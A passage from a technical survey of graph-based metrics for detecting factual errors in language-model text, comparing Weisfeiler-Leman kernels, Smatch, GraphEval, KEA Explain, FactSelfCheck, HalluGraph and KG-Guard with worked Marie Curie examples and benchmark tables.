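4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

The kernel counts the pairs of nodes, one from each graph, that have the same label. It adds up these counts for the original labels and for each round of relabelling. If *c*ᵢ(G, σ) is the number of nodes in graph G with label σ after round *i*, the kernel with *r* rounds is:

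*k*(G, H) = Σᵢ Σσ *c*ᵢ(G, σ) × *c*ᵢ(H, σ), for *i* from 0 to *r*

A common way to scale the result to between 0 and 1 is to divide it by √[*k*(G, G) × *k*(H, H)].

Haskins and Adams, who use this kernel to detect hallucinations, chose five rounds. For the Curie graph with Paris, the matching nodes are:

| Round | Nodes with the same label in both graphs | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Marie Curie, Pierre Curie, Nobel Prize in Physics | 3 |
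| 1 | Pierre Curie, Nobel Prize in Physics | 2 |
| 2 to 5 | None | 0 |

After one round, Marie's label includes Paris in one graph and Warsaw in the other. In the next round, the difference spreads to the nodes connected to hers. The two graphs have 5 matches in total. Comparing either graph with itself gives four matches at each of six stages, or 24, so the scaled score is 5/24, or about 0.21.

The kernel is therefore very sensitive to a single error but poor at counting errors. Suppose a biography states 20 facts, each linking its subject to a different entity, and its errors name entities that the reference lacks:

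| Wrong facts out of 20 | Triple F1 | Kernel score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The first error lowers the kernel score by 0.69 and the second by only 0.02. Haskins and Adams argue that the kernel improves on triple-by-triple comparison because it takes the wider graph into account. This also means one wrong fact can stop correct facts from matching.

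Haskins and Adams used a different threshold for reporting a hallucination on each benchmark, with 0.15 and 0.5 for two sets of news summaries and 0.3 for biographies. A score of 0.21 would pass at the 0.15 threshold but fail at the other two.

The basic kernel ignores relation names, so it treats "birth year" and "date of birth" as the same. But it also gives a perfect score to a text that says Marie divorced Pierre instead of married him. Shervashidze and colleagues note that the method extends easily to labelled edges. The kernel would then treat "birth year" and "date of birth" as different unless another step merged them.

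Haskins and Adams merge similar labels before running the kernel. They group labels by their embeddings, with a maximum average distance of 0.35, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.65. In their example, "capital of France" and "Paris" get the same label. If the program also grouped Paris with Warsaw, the wrong birthplace would get a perfect score.

Gunapala, Mamta and colleagues warn in *Attention-Augmented Knowledge Graph Alignment for Evaluating LLM Factual Consistency* that this clustering depends heavily on the threshold and may merge labels that mean different things in context. They instead take each label's neighbours into account when aligning the graphs.

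The kernel's main advantage over general edit distance is speed. Its running time is proportional to the number of edges times the number of rounds, so it can compare graphs with thousands of nodes.

### Smatch

*Smatch* (Cai and Knight, 2013) scores the similarity between graphs that represent the meaning of a sentence. The nodes are variables, such as *a* and *b*, and separate triples state what each one represents. One graph may use *a* for a boy while another uses *y*, so the program has to work out which variables correspond. Smatch is the highest triple F1 that any one-to-one alignment of the variables can produce.

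Cai and Knight compare "the boy wants to go", which has six triples, with "the boy wants the football", which has five. The best alignment pairs "wants" with "wants", "boy" with "boy", and "go" with "football". Four triples match, giving a precision of 4/5, a recall of 4/6 and a Smatch score of 0.73. The next-best alignment scores only 0.36.

In this format, each Curie graph has seven triples, four that name the nodes and three that relate them. Smatch can align Paris with Warsaw because each graph gives one of them as Marie's birthplace. Their names don't match, but the "born in" triples do, so the score is 6/7, or 0.86. If the graphs instead differ only in that one uses "birth year" and the other "date of birth", all four names match but one relation doesn't, which also gives 6/7.

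Like edit distance with relabelling, Smatch can give a high score to a text in which every statement is false. If the text attributes all three of Curie's facts to Lise Meitner, Smatch aligns Meitner with Curie and again scores the text 6/7.

An evaluator could avoid this by aligning only entities with the same name. The text with Paris would then lose the matches for both the name and the "born in" triple and score 5/7, or 0.71, while the text with "birth year" would still score 0.86.

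Finding the best alignment is NP-complete. Cai and Knight's program starts with one alignment and repeatedly makes the single change that raises the score most, until no change raises it. From one random start, it found the best score 66.5% of the time. When it started by aligning variables that represented the same concept, then tried four more random starts, it found the best score every time. *SMATCH++* (2023) points out that this kind of search gives no measure of how far its score is from the best possible, and tests methods that guarantee the best alignment. *AMR Similarity Metrics from Principles* (2020) describes another score, SemBleu, that avoids the search by removing the variables.

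Smatch also gives little credit for synonyms. *Weisfeiler-Leman in the BAMBOO* (2021) gives the example of a kitten drinking in one graph and a cat slurping in the other. Smatch aligns them correctly, but only the triple that connects the animal to the action matches. S2match, a soft version of Smatch, gives partial credit for similar concepts. Like G-BERTScore, it risks giving credit for similar but incorrect names.

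### Four scores for the same graphs

Han and colleagues used four scores to evaluate graphs that GPT-3.5 extracted from WebNLG texts, with one worked example in the prompt. They also tested GPT-4 with six examples and a much smaller model, T5, that they had trained on the task. KELM-sub contains synthetic sentences based on Wikidata facts. The table's scores are multiplied by 100. Lower is better for edit distance, and higher is better for the others.

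| Dataset and model | Triple F1 | Whole-graph F1 | G-BERTScore | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, GPT-3.5 | 17.29 | 13.43 | 89.59 | 11.46 |
| WebNLG, trained T5 | 54.77 | 45.31 | 93.51 | 9.11 |
| KELM-sub, GPT-4 | 43.46 | 26.50 | 87.60 | 7.97 |
| KELM-sub, trained T5 | 58.45 | 47.26 | 94.12 | 8.48 |

The GPT-3.5 graphs look poor on the first two scores and good on the other two. Differences in wording can produce this pattern. Suppose an extractor gets the Curie facts right but labels the relations "birthplace", "wed" and "received" where the reference has "born in", "married" and "won". No triple matches exactly, so triple F1 and whole-graph F1 are both 0. G-BERTScore is about 0.9 if each pair of triples has a similarity of 0.9. Relabelling three edges gives a normalised edit distance of 3/14, or 0.21.

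False statements can produce the same pattern. The Lise Meitner text also has a triple F1 of 0, but its normalised edit distance is 0.07. Its G-BERTScore could be high because each triple differs from the reference only in the person's name. This entirely false text scores better on edit distance than the correct text with different wording. The four averages for GPT-3.5 therefore can't show how many of its mismatches are real mistakes.

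The exact matches are also concentrated in a few graphs. If the 13.43% of graphs that match completely each have a triple F1 of 100, they contribute 13.43 of the 17.29 points, and the other graphs average only about 4.5.

On WebNLG, the trained T5 had more than three times the triple F1 of GPT-3.5, but its G-BERTScore was only about four points higher. A four-point difference in G-BERTScore can therefore accompany a large difference in exact matches. On KELM-sub, the trained T5 beat GPT-4 on the first three scores but did worse on edit distance.

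Han and colleagues also trained a small model to find missing triples, which GPT-3.5 then added when it revised the graph. This raised G-BERTScore on WebNLG by at most 0.23 points. Three annotators compared 35 pairs of graphs from before and after the corrections, and the majority preferred the corrected graph in 28. The sample included only texts whose graphs had changed, so the comparison doesn't show how often the corrections helped overall.

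### The effect of the matching rule

Triple F1 can vary widely with the rule for matching triples. In *Ranked by the Matcher*, Hakim and Song (2026) studied graphs extracted from reports about computer security threats. They scored one fixed set of triples with seven matching rules, and F1 ranged from 0.16 with exact matching to 0.70 with an embedding threshold of 0.60.

They also compared ten systems under eight matching rules, using graphs that another team had produced with the same language model for every system. Of the 45 possible pairs of systems, the order of 11 depended on the rule. Microsoft's GraphRAG scored 0 with exact matching and 0.41 with a rule that ignored relations. That rule would also accept the claim that Marie divorced Pierre.

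Hakim and Song compared the accuracy of matching rules on 378 cases in which three reviewers had decided whether a triple matched a reference graph. Ten automatic rules, based on words, embeddings or entailment, agreed with the reviewers between 60% and 71% of the time, while an LLM judge agreed 86% of the time. Exact matching missed 40% of the matches that the reviewers accepted.

A soft matching rule can also hide changes to a graph. One step in Hakim and Song's system standardises names, and with one language model it changed 54 of 1,571 triples. F1 stayed the same to four decimal places because the rule accepted both versions of each name.

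Combining documents before matching can also raise scores, because a triple from one report may match the reference for another. This increased correct matches by 6.4% in Hakim and Song's data. They recommend matching within each document, stating the matching rule precisely and reporting scores under several rules. Only five of the 12 publications they examined described their rule well enough for others to reproduce it.

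### Checking triples against the source text

GraphEval, by Sansford and colleagues, uses an NLI model to check whether the source text supports each generated triple, so it needs no reference graph.

The evaluator therefore doesn't have to worry about facts that the extractor missed in the source. The source and the triple can also use different words. A source sentence saying that Curie was born on 7 November 1867 supports the triple (Marie Curie, birth year, 1867), but the triple doesn't support the sentence, because it doesn't give the day or month. An NLI model can distinguish between these two directions, whereas G-BERTScore gives the same score for both.

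If the source says that Curie was born in Warsaw, a good NLI model should reject a sentence saying she was born in Paris, even though the two sentences are similar. Some NLI models also distinguish contradictions from statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Haskins and Adams describe a system called FactAlign that uses this distinction to separate distorted facts from unsupported additions.

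Sansford and colleagues also used the failed triples to correct the text, and report that their method fixed most of the hallucinations.

But the method can't detect omissions, because it checks only the claims in the generated text. The share of supported triples is a form of precision, with no corresponding measure of recall. To measure omissions, the evaluator would have to extract facts from the source and check them against the generated text.

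The result also depends on a classifier whose reasoning is hard to inspect. With exact matching, a user can see that "Paris" and "Warsaw" differ, but an NLI model outputs only a probability. Checking triples one at a time can remove context too. If the extractor reduces "Curie may have visited Vienna" to (Curie, visited, Vienna), the classifier evaluates a stronger claim than the one in the text.

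NLI models also handle long sources poorly. GraphEval+, from *Graphing the Truth*, therefore gives the classifier only the nearest source triples, but this again requires extracting triples from the source. If the extractor misses Curie's birthplace, or the search selects the wrong triples, the classifier may reject a true statement because the evidence was missing from its input.

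## How well the scores agree with human judgement

A graph-based score is useful only if it identifies roughly the same faulty texts as a careful human reader. Researchers have tested this on biographies, news summaries and answers to legal questions. In some studies, people rated whole texts or marked individual sentences as accurate or inaccurate. In others, researchers inserted the errors themselves, so they didn't need human ratings to know where the errors were.

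Few studies compare a score with a human count of errors, although the scores are meant to count errors. Researchers have done so for RadGraph F1, which compares the entities and relations in chest X-ray reports, by checking it against the number of errors that radiologists found.

### Ratings of Wikipedia summaries

Goodrich and colleagues used a neural network to write opening sections for Wikipedia articles, then compared each one with the real opening section. Their score is the share of generated triples whose object matches the real section, counting only triples whose subject and relation also appear there.

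Four people rated the factual accuracy of the generated texts from 1 to 5. They considered only claims that the real section supported or refuted, which are also the only claims that count towards the score, and gave a 1 to any text without such claims. They rated 30 texts about actors, whose biographies mostly contain facts that the extractors handle well, and 30 about subjects chosen at random. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 for actors and 0.75 for random subjects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance.

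The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the texts matched the human ranking, as a Spearman correlation.

| Score | Actors | Random subjects |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (single words) | 0.583 | 0.384 |
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs) | 0.639 | 0.435 |
| OpenIE triples | 0.258 | 0.128 |
| Classifier that detects any relation between two entities | 0.596 | 0.200 |
| Classifier that names the relation | 0.523 | 0.250 |
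| End-to-end extractor | 0.645 | 0.314 |
| End-to-end extractor, filtered text | 0.668 | 0.453 |

The best extractor beat the best ROUGE score by 0.029 on actors and 0.018 on random subjects. With only 30 texts, the 95% interval around 0.668 is roughly 0.4 to 0.8, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

For the last row, the researchers removed every sentence in which their program found no entities, and the lead depended on this filter too. Without the filter, the same extractor's correlation on random subjects was lower than that of every version of ROUGE they tested.

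The results with these ratings differ from those of the experiment in which Goodrich and colleagues swapped names, dates and places in real articles. There, the classifier that detects any relation came closest to the true accuracy, and ROUGE scores hardly changed in response to the errors. But on random subjects, the same classifier's correlation with human ratings was less than half that of ROUGE-2. A score can therefore do well on artificial swaps and still rank real output poorly. One likely reason is that a bad summary usually differs from the reference in many ways at once, so word overlap falls along with accuracy.

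### GraphEval on news summaries

Many later studies treat the problem as a yes-or-no decision about whether a text contains an error. A common measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty texts that the detector flags and the share of error-free texts that it passes. A detector that gives every text the same verdict scores 50%, however rare errors are.

Sansford and colleagues used it to test whether GraphEval's triples help an entailment model. They ran three such models on whole summaries, then on the triples Claude 2 extracted from those summaries, checking both against the full source article.

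They used three sets of summaries with human labels:

- SummEval has 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. People rated their consistency with the article from 1 to 5, and Sansford and colleagues counted anything below 5 as faulty.
- QAGS-C has 235 summaries of articles from the same outlets. Three people judged each sentence, and a summary counted as consistent only if the majority accepted every sentence.
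- QAGS-X has 239 much shorter summaries, labelled in the same way.

The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, first for the entailment model alone and then with triples.

| Entailment model | SummEval (63 words on average) | QAGS-C (49 words) | QAGS-X (18 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 → 71.5 | 63.5 → 72.2 | 75.5 → 75.2 |
| TRUE | 61.3 → 72.4 | 61.8 → 71.7 | 72.6 → 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 → 79.2 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 79.0 → 79.6 |

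The average gain was 6.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3. This average weights each benchmark by its size, so SummEval dominates it. With equal weights, the gain is about 4.8 points.

On QAGS-X, triples made almost no difference. Sansford and colleagues suggest that an 18-word summary rarely contains several facts to check separately, and that extracting triples may lose some of the summary's finer meaning. On the two benchmarks with longer summaries, TrueTeacher performed best without triples and gained the least from adding them.

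Triples also helped a small model outscore a large one. HHEM needs 738 MB of memory and TRUE needs 45.5 GB, yet HHEM with triples beat TRUE without them on all three benchmarks. The comparison leaves out the computing resources used by the extractor, which is itself a large language model.

The experiment doesn't establish that the graph structure caused the improvement. GraphEval flags a summary if any one triple fails, so a summary with ten triples has ten chances to be flagged. The plain model makes a single judgement at the same threshold, and lowering its threshold might have produced some of the same gain. Sansford and colleagues describe SummaC, an earlier method that checks summaries sentence by sentence, but they don't include it in the comparison. Splitting a text into sentences might have helped as much as splitting it into triples.

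Sansford and colleagues tested their correction method, GraphCorrect, without human judges. It uses an LLM to fix each failed triple and then put the new information back into the text. By GraphEval's measure, this removed the errors from 54% to 70% of the flagged summaries, depending on the benchmark and entailment model. But GraphEval had also selected the summaries to correct, so an error it missed the first time could remain undetected. They call these "believed" corrections and recommend checking them by hand.

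### KEA Explain on the same benchmarks

Haskins and Adams tested their system, KEA Explain, on SummEval and QAGS-C, and on a set of biographies called WikiBio. It scores texts with a graph kernel and reports an error when the similarity is below a threshold. The later journal article gives the same results as the conference paper:

| Benchmark | Threshold | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
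|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.276 | 0.736 | 0.401 |
| QAGS-C | 0.50 | 0.711 | 0.492 | 0.656 | 0.562 |
| WikiBio | 0.30 | 0.523 | 0.734 | 0.984 | 0.841 |

Precision here is the share of flagged texts or sentences that contain an error, and recall is the share of texts or sentences with errors that the system flags.

Haskins and Adams compare KEA Explain's balanced accuracies with those published for GraphEval. KEA Explain ranks second of seven methods on SummEval, behind GraphEval with TrueTeacher, and fifth on QAGS-C. The comparison is not exact, because the two studies labelled the summaries differently. On SummEval, Haskins and Adams counted a summary as faulty only if its rating was below 4, while Sansford and colleagues used a cut-off of 5, so a summary rated 4 was sound in the first study and faulty in the second. The studies also used different methods to turn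 the sentence judgements in QAGS-C into labels.

KEA Explain also had an advantage because Haskins and Adams chose its threshold on each benchmark to maximise the reported score, while Sansford and colleagues kept theirs at 0.5. A user with a new kind of document and no labelled examples would have to guess a threshold, and the best value for QAGS-C was more than three times the best value for SummEval. Haskins and Adams list this as a limitation and suggest finding ways to set the threshold automatically.

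The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen faulty text as worse than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. KEA Explain's AUC was 0.79 on SummEval and 0.70 on QAGS-C. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used the benchmarks to choose the cut-off for merging similar labels.

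On SummEval, the system had low precision despite a balanced accuracy of 0.761. Together, the reported scores imply that about 10% of the summaries were faulty under the looser cut-off. In a batch of 1,000, the system would catch about 74 of the 100 faulty summaries and wrongly flag about 193 of the 900 sound ones, so almost three in four of its warnings would be false alarms.

Haskins and Adams suggest that QAGS-C was harder because its shorter texts produce less informative graphs. This fits with GraphEval not improving results on 18-word summaries. However, GraphEval's average gain was about 7 points on both QAGS-C and SummEval, so the difference in text length (49 versus 63 words) may not be the main cause.

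### Human ratings of the edit-based explanations

KEA Explain uses edit distance to explain errors after the kernel has detected them. In one case, a summary said the cricketer Ben Stokes broke his neck, but the article said he broke his wrist by punching a locker. The explanation included both injuries, so a reader could see what to correct.

Haskins and Adams evaluated explanations for 20 SummEval summaries with consistency ratings of 3 or less. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for detail, completeness, accuracy and trustworthiness. The average score was 4.85 for the least consistent summaries, 4.15 for the middle group and 3.15 for those with the mildest errors.

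Mild errors are less likely to produce two triples that agree in two parts and clearly differ in the third. Without such a pair, the edit distance algorithm has few clear differences to find, and the LLM that writes the explanation has to identify the error with little help. The test is small, and it measures how good the explanations are, not whether the number of edits matches the number of errors.

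### WikiBio and the score for flagging everything

WikiBio contains 238 biographies written by GPT-3, divided into 1,908 sentences. People marked each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or very inaccurate. Haskins and Adams treated both kinds of inaccuracy as errors, so 73% of the sentences counted as faulty.

A program that flagged every sentence would have a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.73 × 1 / (0.73 + 1), or about 0.844, slightly higher than KEA Explain's 0.841.

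The table compares this with the results Haskins and Adams report. SelfCheckGPT generates several answers to the same prompt and looks for disagreements among them. AlignScore is a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. The last column follows from the precision and recall, assuming 73% of the sentences are faulty.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accurate sentences passed |
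|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every sentence | 0.730 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0% |
| KEA Explain | 0.734 | 0.984 | 0.841 | about 4% |
| AlignScore | 0.809 | 0.981 | 0.886 | about 37% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 | 0.917 | 0.879 | about 54% |

KEA Explain's balanced accuracy of 0.523 implies that it passed a slightly higher share of the accurate sentences, about 6%. By either figure, it flagged nearly all the sentences, accurate or not. SelfCheckGPT's F1 is only 0.038 higher, but it passed more than half of the accurate sentences.

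Haskins and Adams chose the WikiBio threshold to maximise F1, which rewards flagging almost everything when most sentences are faulty. They report high recall with a tendency towards false alarms, which they attribute mainly to obscure entities that their program could not find in Wikidata. The journal article argues that missing an error is usually worse than raising a false alarm. That may be true, but a detector that passes only one in 20 accurate sentences does little to help a user decide what to check.

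*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on the same biographies with a method that needs no reference graph. The method extracts triples from a biography and from several other answers to the same prompt, then measures how often the other answers support each triple. For example, if one of five other answers also says that Marie Curie was born in Paris, the simplest version gives that triple an error score of 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

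They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scored 0.730 on WikiBio, close to the 0.77 that Haskins and Adams report for KEA Explain. These are the results for the main methods that Sawczyn and colleagues tested, including their second benchmark, FavaMultiSamples, which covers a wider range of subjects:

| Method | WikiBio | FavaMultiSamples |
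|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.730 | 0.217 |
| Share of other answers with the same triple | 0.885 | 0.485 |
| LLM compares each triple with the other graphs | 0.918 | 0.406 |
| LLM compares each triple with the other texts | 0.925 | 0.428 |
| SelfCheckGPT, whole sentences | 0.936 | 0.469 |

On WikiBio, comparing each triple directly with the text of the other answers worked slightly better than extracting graphs from those answers, and SelfCheckGPT, which uses no triples, did better than both. On FavaMultiSamples, counting identical triples worked best. Sawczyn and colleagues think the best method depends on features of the texts, such as their length and factual density.

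All these methods measure whether a model's answers agree with each other, so a mistake the model makes every time would look like a fact. But they didn't need a threshold chosen on the test data. Sawczyn and colleagues consider that kind of tuning methodologically wrong on WikiBio, which has no separate training set. They chose not to compare their results with GCA, another graph-based system, because its developers had tuned six settings on WikiBio.

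Both benchmarks have human labels only for whole sentences, so Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o label 5,488 individual triples using the subjects' real Wikipedia biographies. Comparing triples with the other texts scored 0.934 on these labels, while SelfCheckGPT, which gave each triple the score of its sentence, scored 0.862. This suggests that triples are better for locating an error than for deciding whether a sentence contains one, although the labels came from a model rather than people.

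### FactAlign

FactAlign also extracts graphs from both the source and the generated text. As Haskins and Adams describe it, the system uses embeddings to find the source triple closest to each generated triple, and reports an error if the similarity is too low. An entailment model then separates contradictions from unsupported additions.

Haskins and Adams report that FactAlign is highly accurate without any training, but note two weaknesses. It leaves out entities that aren't names, so a graph might lack Curie's occupation. It also compares every generated triple with every source triple, which is slow for long documents. Haskins and Adams took the SelfCheckGPT and AlignScore results for WikiBio from the FactAlign paper instead of rerunning those methods.

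### Legal answers with inserted errors

Noël and colleagues tested HalluGraph, which combines entity grounding with relation preservation, on more than 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, half from 25 commercial leases and half from 25 appeal court opinions. The researchers made each false answer by altering a correct one, so the labels record which answers they altered rather than how lawyers judged them.

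HalluGraph found entities with a named-entity recogniser extended for legal text, and relations with a small language model such as Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the AUC for HalluGraph and two baselines. The last two rows are control tests on text about coral biology and economics.

| Test | HalluGraph | Entailment model | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Case law | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
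| Coral biology | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Economics | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The entailment model nearly matched HalluGraph on contracts. On another set of contracts, which had more convoluted clauses, HalluGraph's AUC fell to about 0.85 because the extractor sometimes missed entities in correct answers.

The way the researchers made the errors favours HalluGraph. If they replace "Westfield Properties LLC" with a company that the lease never mentions, entity grounding must fall as long as the extractor finds the new name. On the legal tests, entity grounding alone had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for relation preservation and 0.89 for the two together. Most of HalluGraph's performance therefore came from looking for unfamiliar names, which does not require a graph. An LLM summarising a real lease might make different mistakes, such as confusing the duties of two companies that both appear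 in it.

*PARALLAX* (2026) proposes a check for this kind of problem in studies that detect hallucinations from a model's internal signals. For every AUC above 0.85, it compares the detector with a baseline that uses only text similarity. If the difference is less than 0.05, it flags the result as a possible artifact of how the benchmark was built. HalluGraph would easily pass this check with BERTScore as the baseline, but a baseline that searches for new names would be a harder test.

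HalluGraph had an AUC of 0.42, worse than guessing, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of short questions about common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA texts averaged 85 words and 6.2 entities, compared with 520 words and 24.1 entities for the contracts, and more than 70% of the TruthfulQA examples produced empty or nearly empty graphs. Noël and colleagues conclude that the method needs long texts with many entities, and recommend it for contracts and court opinions of more than 400 words.

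Length is probably only part of the explanation. TruthfulQA tests whether an answer repeats a popular false belief, and such an answer can use the same names as a correct one. Entity grounding would then give both answers the same score, even if the extractor made no mistakes.

### Comparing edit distance with human labels

None of these detectors uses edit distance as its score. Most recent work that does use it has a different purpose. Sbodio and colleagues use it to grade extracted graphs, and Revalor and colleagues use it to measure how much a model's chains of reasoning differ from one another.

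*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses edit distance to evaluate models that process images and text, and explains why the results can't be compared directly with human labels. The annotators flagged invented content but not omissions. Edit distance counts both, so an accurate but incomplete answer has a high distance even though the annotators flagged nothing in it.

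The paper therefore starts from the part that the generated graph G and the reference graph H share, written G ∩ H, after matching words with the same meaning. It defines two distances:

GED_hal = GED(G ∩ H, G)

GED_cov = GED(G ∩ H, G ∪ H)

The first measures only what the model added to the shared facts. The second measures the cost of expanding the shared facts to include everything in either graph. These are the results for three texts about Marie Curie, if each inserted node or edge costs 1:

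| Text | GED_hal | GED_cov |
|---|---|---|
| Gives Paris as her birthplace | 2 | 4 |
| Leaves out her birthplace | 0 | 2 |
| Gives all three facts and adds a laboratory | 2 | 2 |

Only GED_hal corresponds to what the annotators marked. Despite its name, GED_cov rises when a text adds something as well as when it omits something. In these examples, subtracting GED_hal from GED_cov gives the distance due to omissions alone, which is 2, 2 and 0.

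*XQDT* (2026) similarly separates the two kinds of error when evaluating text generated from structured data. It judges small units of content, combines the results into precision, recall and F1, and compares each with a matching human score. For one dataset, it uses the multilingual precision and recall ratings that Soto Martinez and colleagues collected. For another, it estimates human precision by multiplying correctness and relevance ratings, and uses data coverage ratings as recall.

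Its models agreed with the precision and recall ratings more closely than the baseline scores did. On an older set of 223 texts from nine systems, their rankings of individual texts were also closer to human rankings. But their Pearson correlations on that set, which compare the scores themselves instead of the rankings, were only about as good as those of the strongest baselines.

### Language models as judges

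An evaluator could also skip the graph comparison and ask a language model whether a text is correct. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compared such judges with a graph-based detector on a narrower task. A language model answered questions by choosing entities from part of a knowledge graph, and the task was to identify the wrong choices. The test involved no extraction from text, and the correct answers came from the question sets rather than from human ratings of whole answers.

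KG-Guard is a small neural network that passes information along the edges of the graph and then classifies each chosen entity. The table gives F1 for detecting wrong answers on three question sets. Both judges received the graph, a summary of the answering model's reasoning and the triples it cited.

| Detector | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
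| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout as judge | 41.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| Call every answer wrong | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

As with WikiBio, labelling every answer wrong gets a surprisingly high F1. It scored 83.5 on both the second and third sets because more than 71% of their answers were wrong. The area under the precision-recall curve separates the methods better. By this measure, KG-Guard scored 94.2 and 90.0 on those sets, while labelling every answer wrong scored just under 72 on each.

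GPT-5-mini tended to flag too few answers as wrong. On WebQSP, 85.3% of the answers it flagged were wrong, but it found only 45.3% of the wrong answers. Giving the judges more information did not consistently help.

KG-Guard had the advantage of training on labelled answers from the same question-answering system, while the judges had only a prompt. When the researchers retrained KG-Guard for another question-answering system, GPT-5-mini had the best average rank. Both judges are also weaker than the best language models of late 2026, so the results don't show how a graph-based detector would compare with those models.

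A language-model judge can also use a graph. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) gives the judge a graph of the relationships between a story's characters to help it keep track of the story, and the judge then decides whether each statement is true. The resulting score, NarrativeFactScore, was the only one tested that correlated strongly with human ratings of factual accuracy on every dataset, including one whose sources averaged more than 100,000 words. The correlation was lower when the researchers removed the character graph.

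## Which errors the scores register and which they miss

This section assumes that the extractor makes no mistakes and that the reference graph contains every relevant fact, so any triple missing from the reference is false. A score can still mislead, because it may weigh errors oddly and some errors may not fit into triples at all.

The examples use a reference with five facts: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, married Pierre Curie, won the Nobel Prize in Physics and was the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie, and Pierre was born in Paris. Its graph has six nodes and five edges.

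### Seven errors under three scores

In the table, each edit counts as 1, and the normalised distance is in brackets. With relabelling, the program may rename both entities and relations, but with fixed entities it may rename only relations.

| Error in the text | Edit distance with relabelling | Edit distance with fixed entities | Triple F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object: Marie was born in London | 1 (0.05) | 4 (0.18) | 0.80 |
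| Wrong relation: Marie divorced Pierre | 1 (0.05) | 1 (0.05) | 0.80 |
| Reversed direction: Irène was Marie's mother | 2 (0.09) | 2 (0.09) | 0.80 |
| Invented fact, new entity: Marie ran a bakery | 2 (0.08) | 2 (0.08) | 0.91 |
| Invented fact, known entities: Irène was born in Warsaw | 1 (0.04) | 1 (0.04) | 0.91 |
| Omission: the text leaves out the Nobel Prize | 2 (0.10) | 2 (0.10) | 0.89 |
| Exchanged birthplaces: Marie was born in Paris and Pierre in Warsaw | 2 (0.09) | 4 (0.18) | 0.60 |

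All three scores register every error, but they rank the errors differently. With relabelling, the text that gives London as Marie's birthplace scores better than the text that leaves out her Nobel Prize, although only the London text contains a false statement.

With fixed entities, the London error adds as much to the edit distance as exchanging two birthplaces, even though the exchange makes two statements false. Both exchanged cities are already in the graph, so only the edges have to change. For the same reason, the false claim about Irène's birthplace adds half as much as the one about the bakery. A model that mixes up names already in the graph will therefore tend to score better than one that introduces new ones.

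Triple F1 avoids this because it counts only triples. A wrong object, a wrong relation and a reversed relation each lower the score by the same amount, and the exchanged birthplaces lower it by twice as much.

All three scores would penalise a text for saying that Pierre married Marie if the reference says that Marie married Pierre, just as they penalise the reversed relation between Marie and Irène. An evaluator can prevent this by putting the names in a fixed order for relations that work in both directions.

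Scores that compare texts directly have more trouble with relations. In *Semantic-KG*, Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced nodes and edges in knowledge graphs, then had an LLM write texts from the original and altered graphs. In one example, a drug might decrease the effect of another condition instead of increasing it. They tested whether word-overlap scores, embeddings and LLM judges could distinguish the altered texts from paraphrases of the originals. Many of these methods did worse when an edge had changed than when a node had. They didn't test graph scores, but triple F1 would count a changed relation as a full error.

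### A wrong central entity

Suppose the reference contains Marie Curie's discovery of polonium instead of Pierre's birthplace, so that all five facts are about her. If a text attributes all five to the physicist Lise Meitner, every statement is false and triple F1 is 0.

If relabelling is allowed, changing one name corrects the whole graph, as in the earlier version with three facts. Each graph has six nodes and five edges, so the normalised distance is 1/(11 + 11), or 1/22. A text that correctly describes Curie but omits one fact gets 2/20, more than twice as high. A text with no true statements therefore scores better than one with no false statements.

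Longer texts make the problem worse:

| Facts attributed to Meitner | Edit distance with relabelling | Edit distance with fixed entities | Triple F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/22 ≈ 0.05 | 12/22 ≈ 0.55 | 0 |
| 20 | 1/82 ≈ 0.01 | 42/82 ≈ 0.51 | 0 |

As the number of false statements rises from 5 to 20, the normalised distance with relabelling falls from 0.05 to 0.01. Keeping the entities fixed helps, but the distance stays close to 0.5 because Warsaw, polonium and the other objects still match.

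A reader who trusts the text will come away with five false beliefs about Meitner, so the low distance understates how much false information the text contains. It is a reasonable measure of editing effort, since the writer made only one mistake and an editor could fix it by replacing one name.

*Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) gives a real example from a news summary. The source article reported that the cricketer Chris Tremlett had announced his retirement, but the summary named James Tremlett. Human raters gave the summary 0 for factual consistency, while the paper's metric, SRLScore, gave it 0.87.

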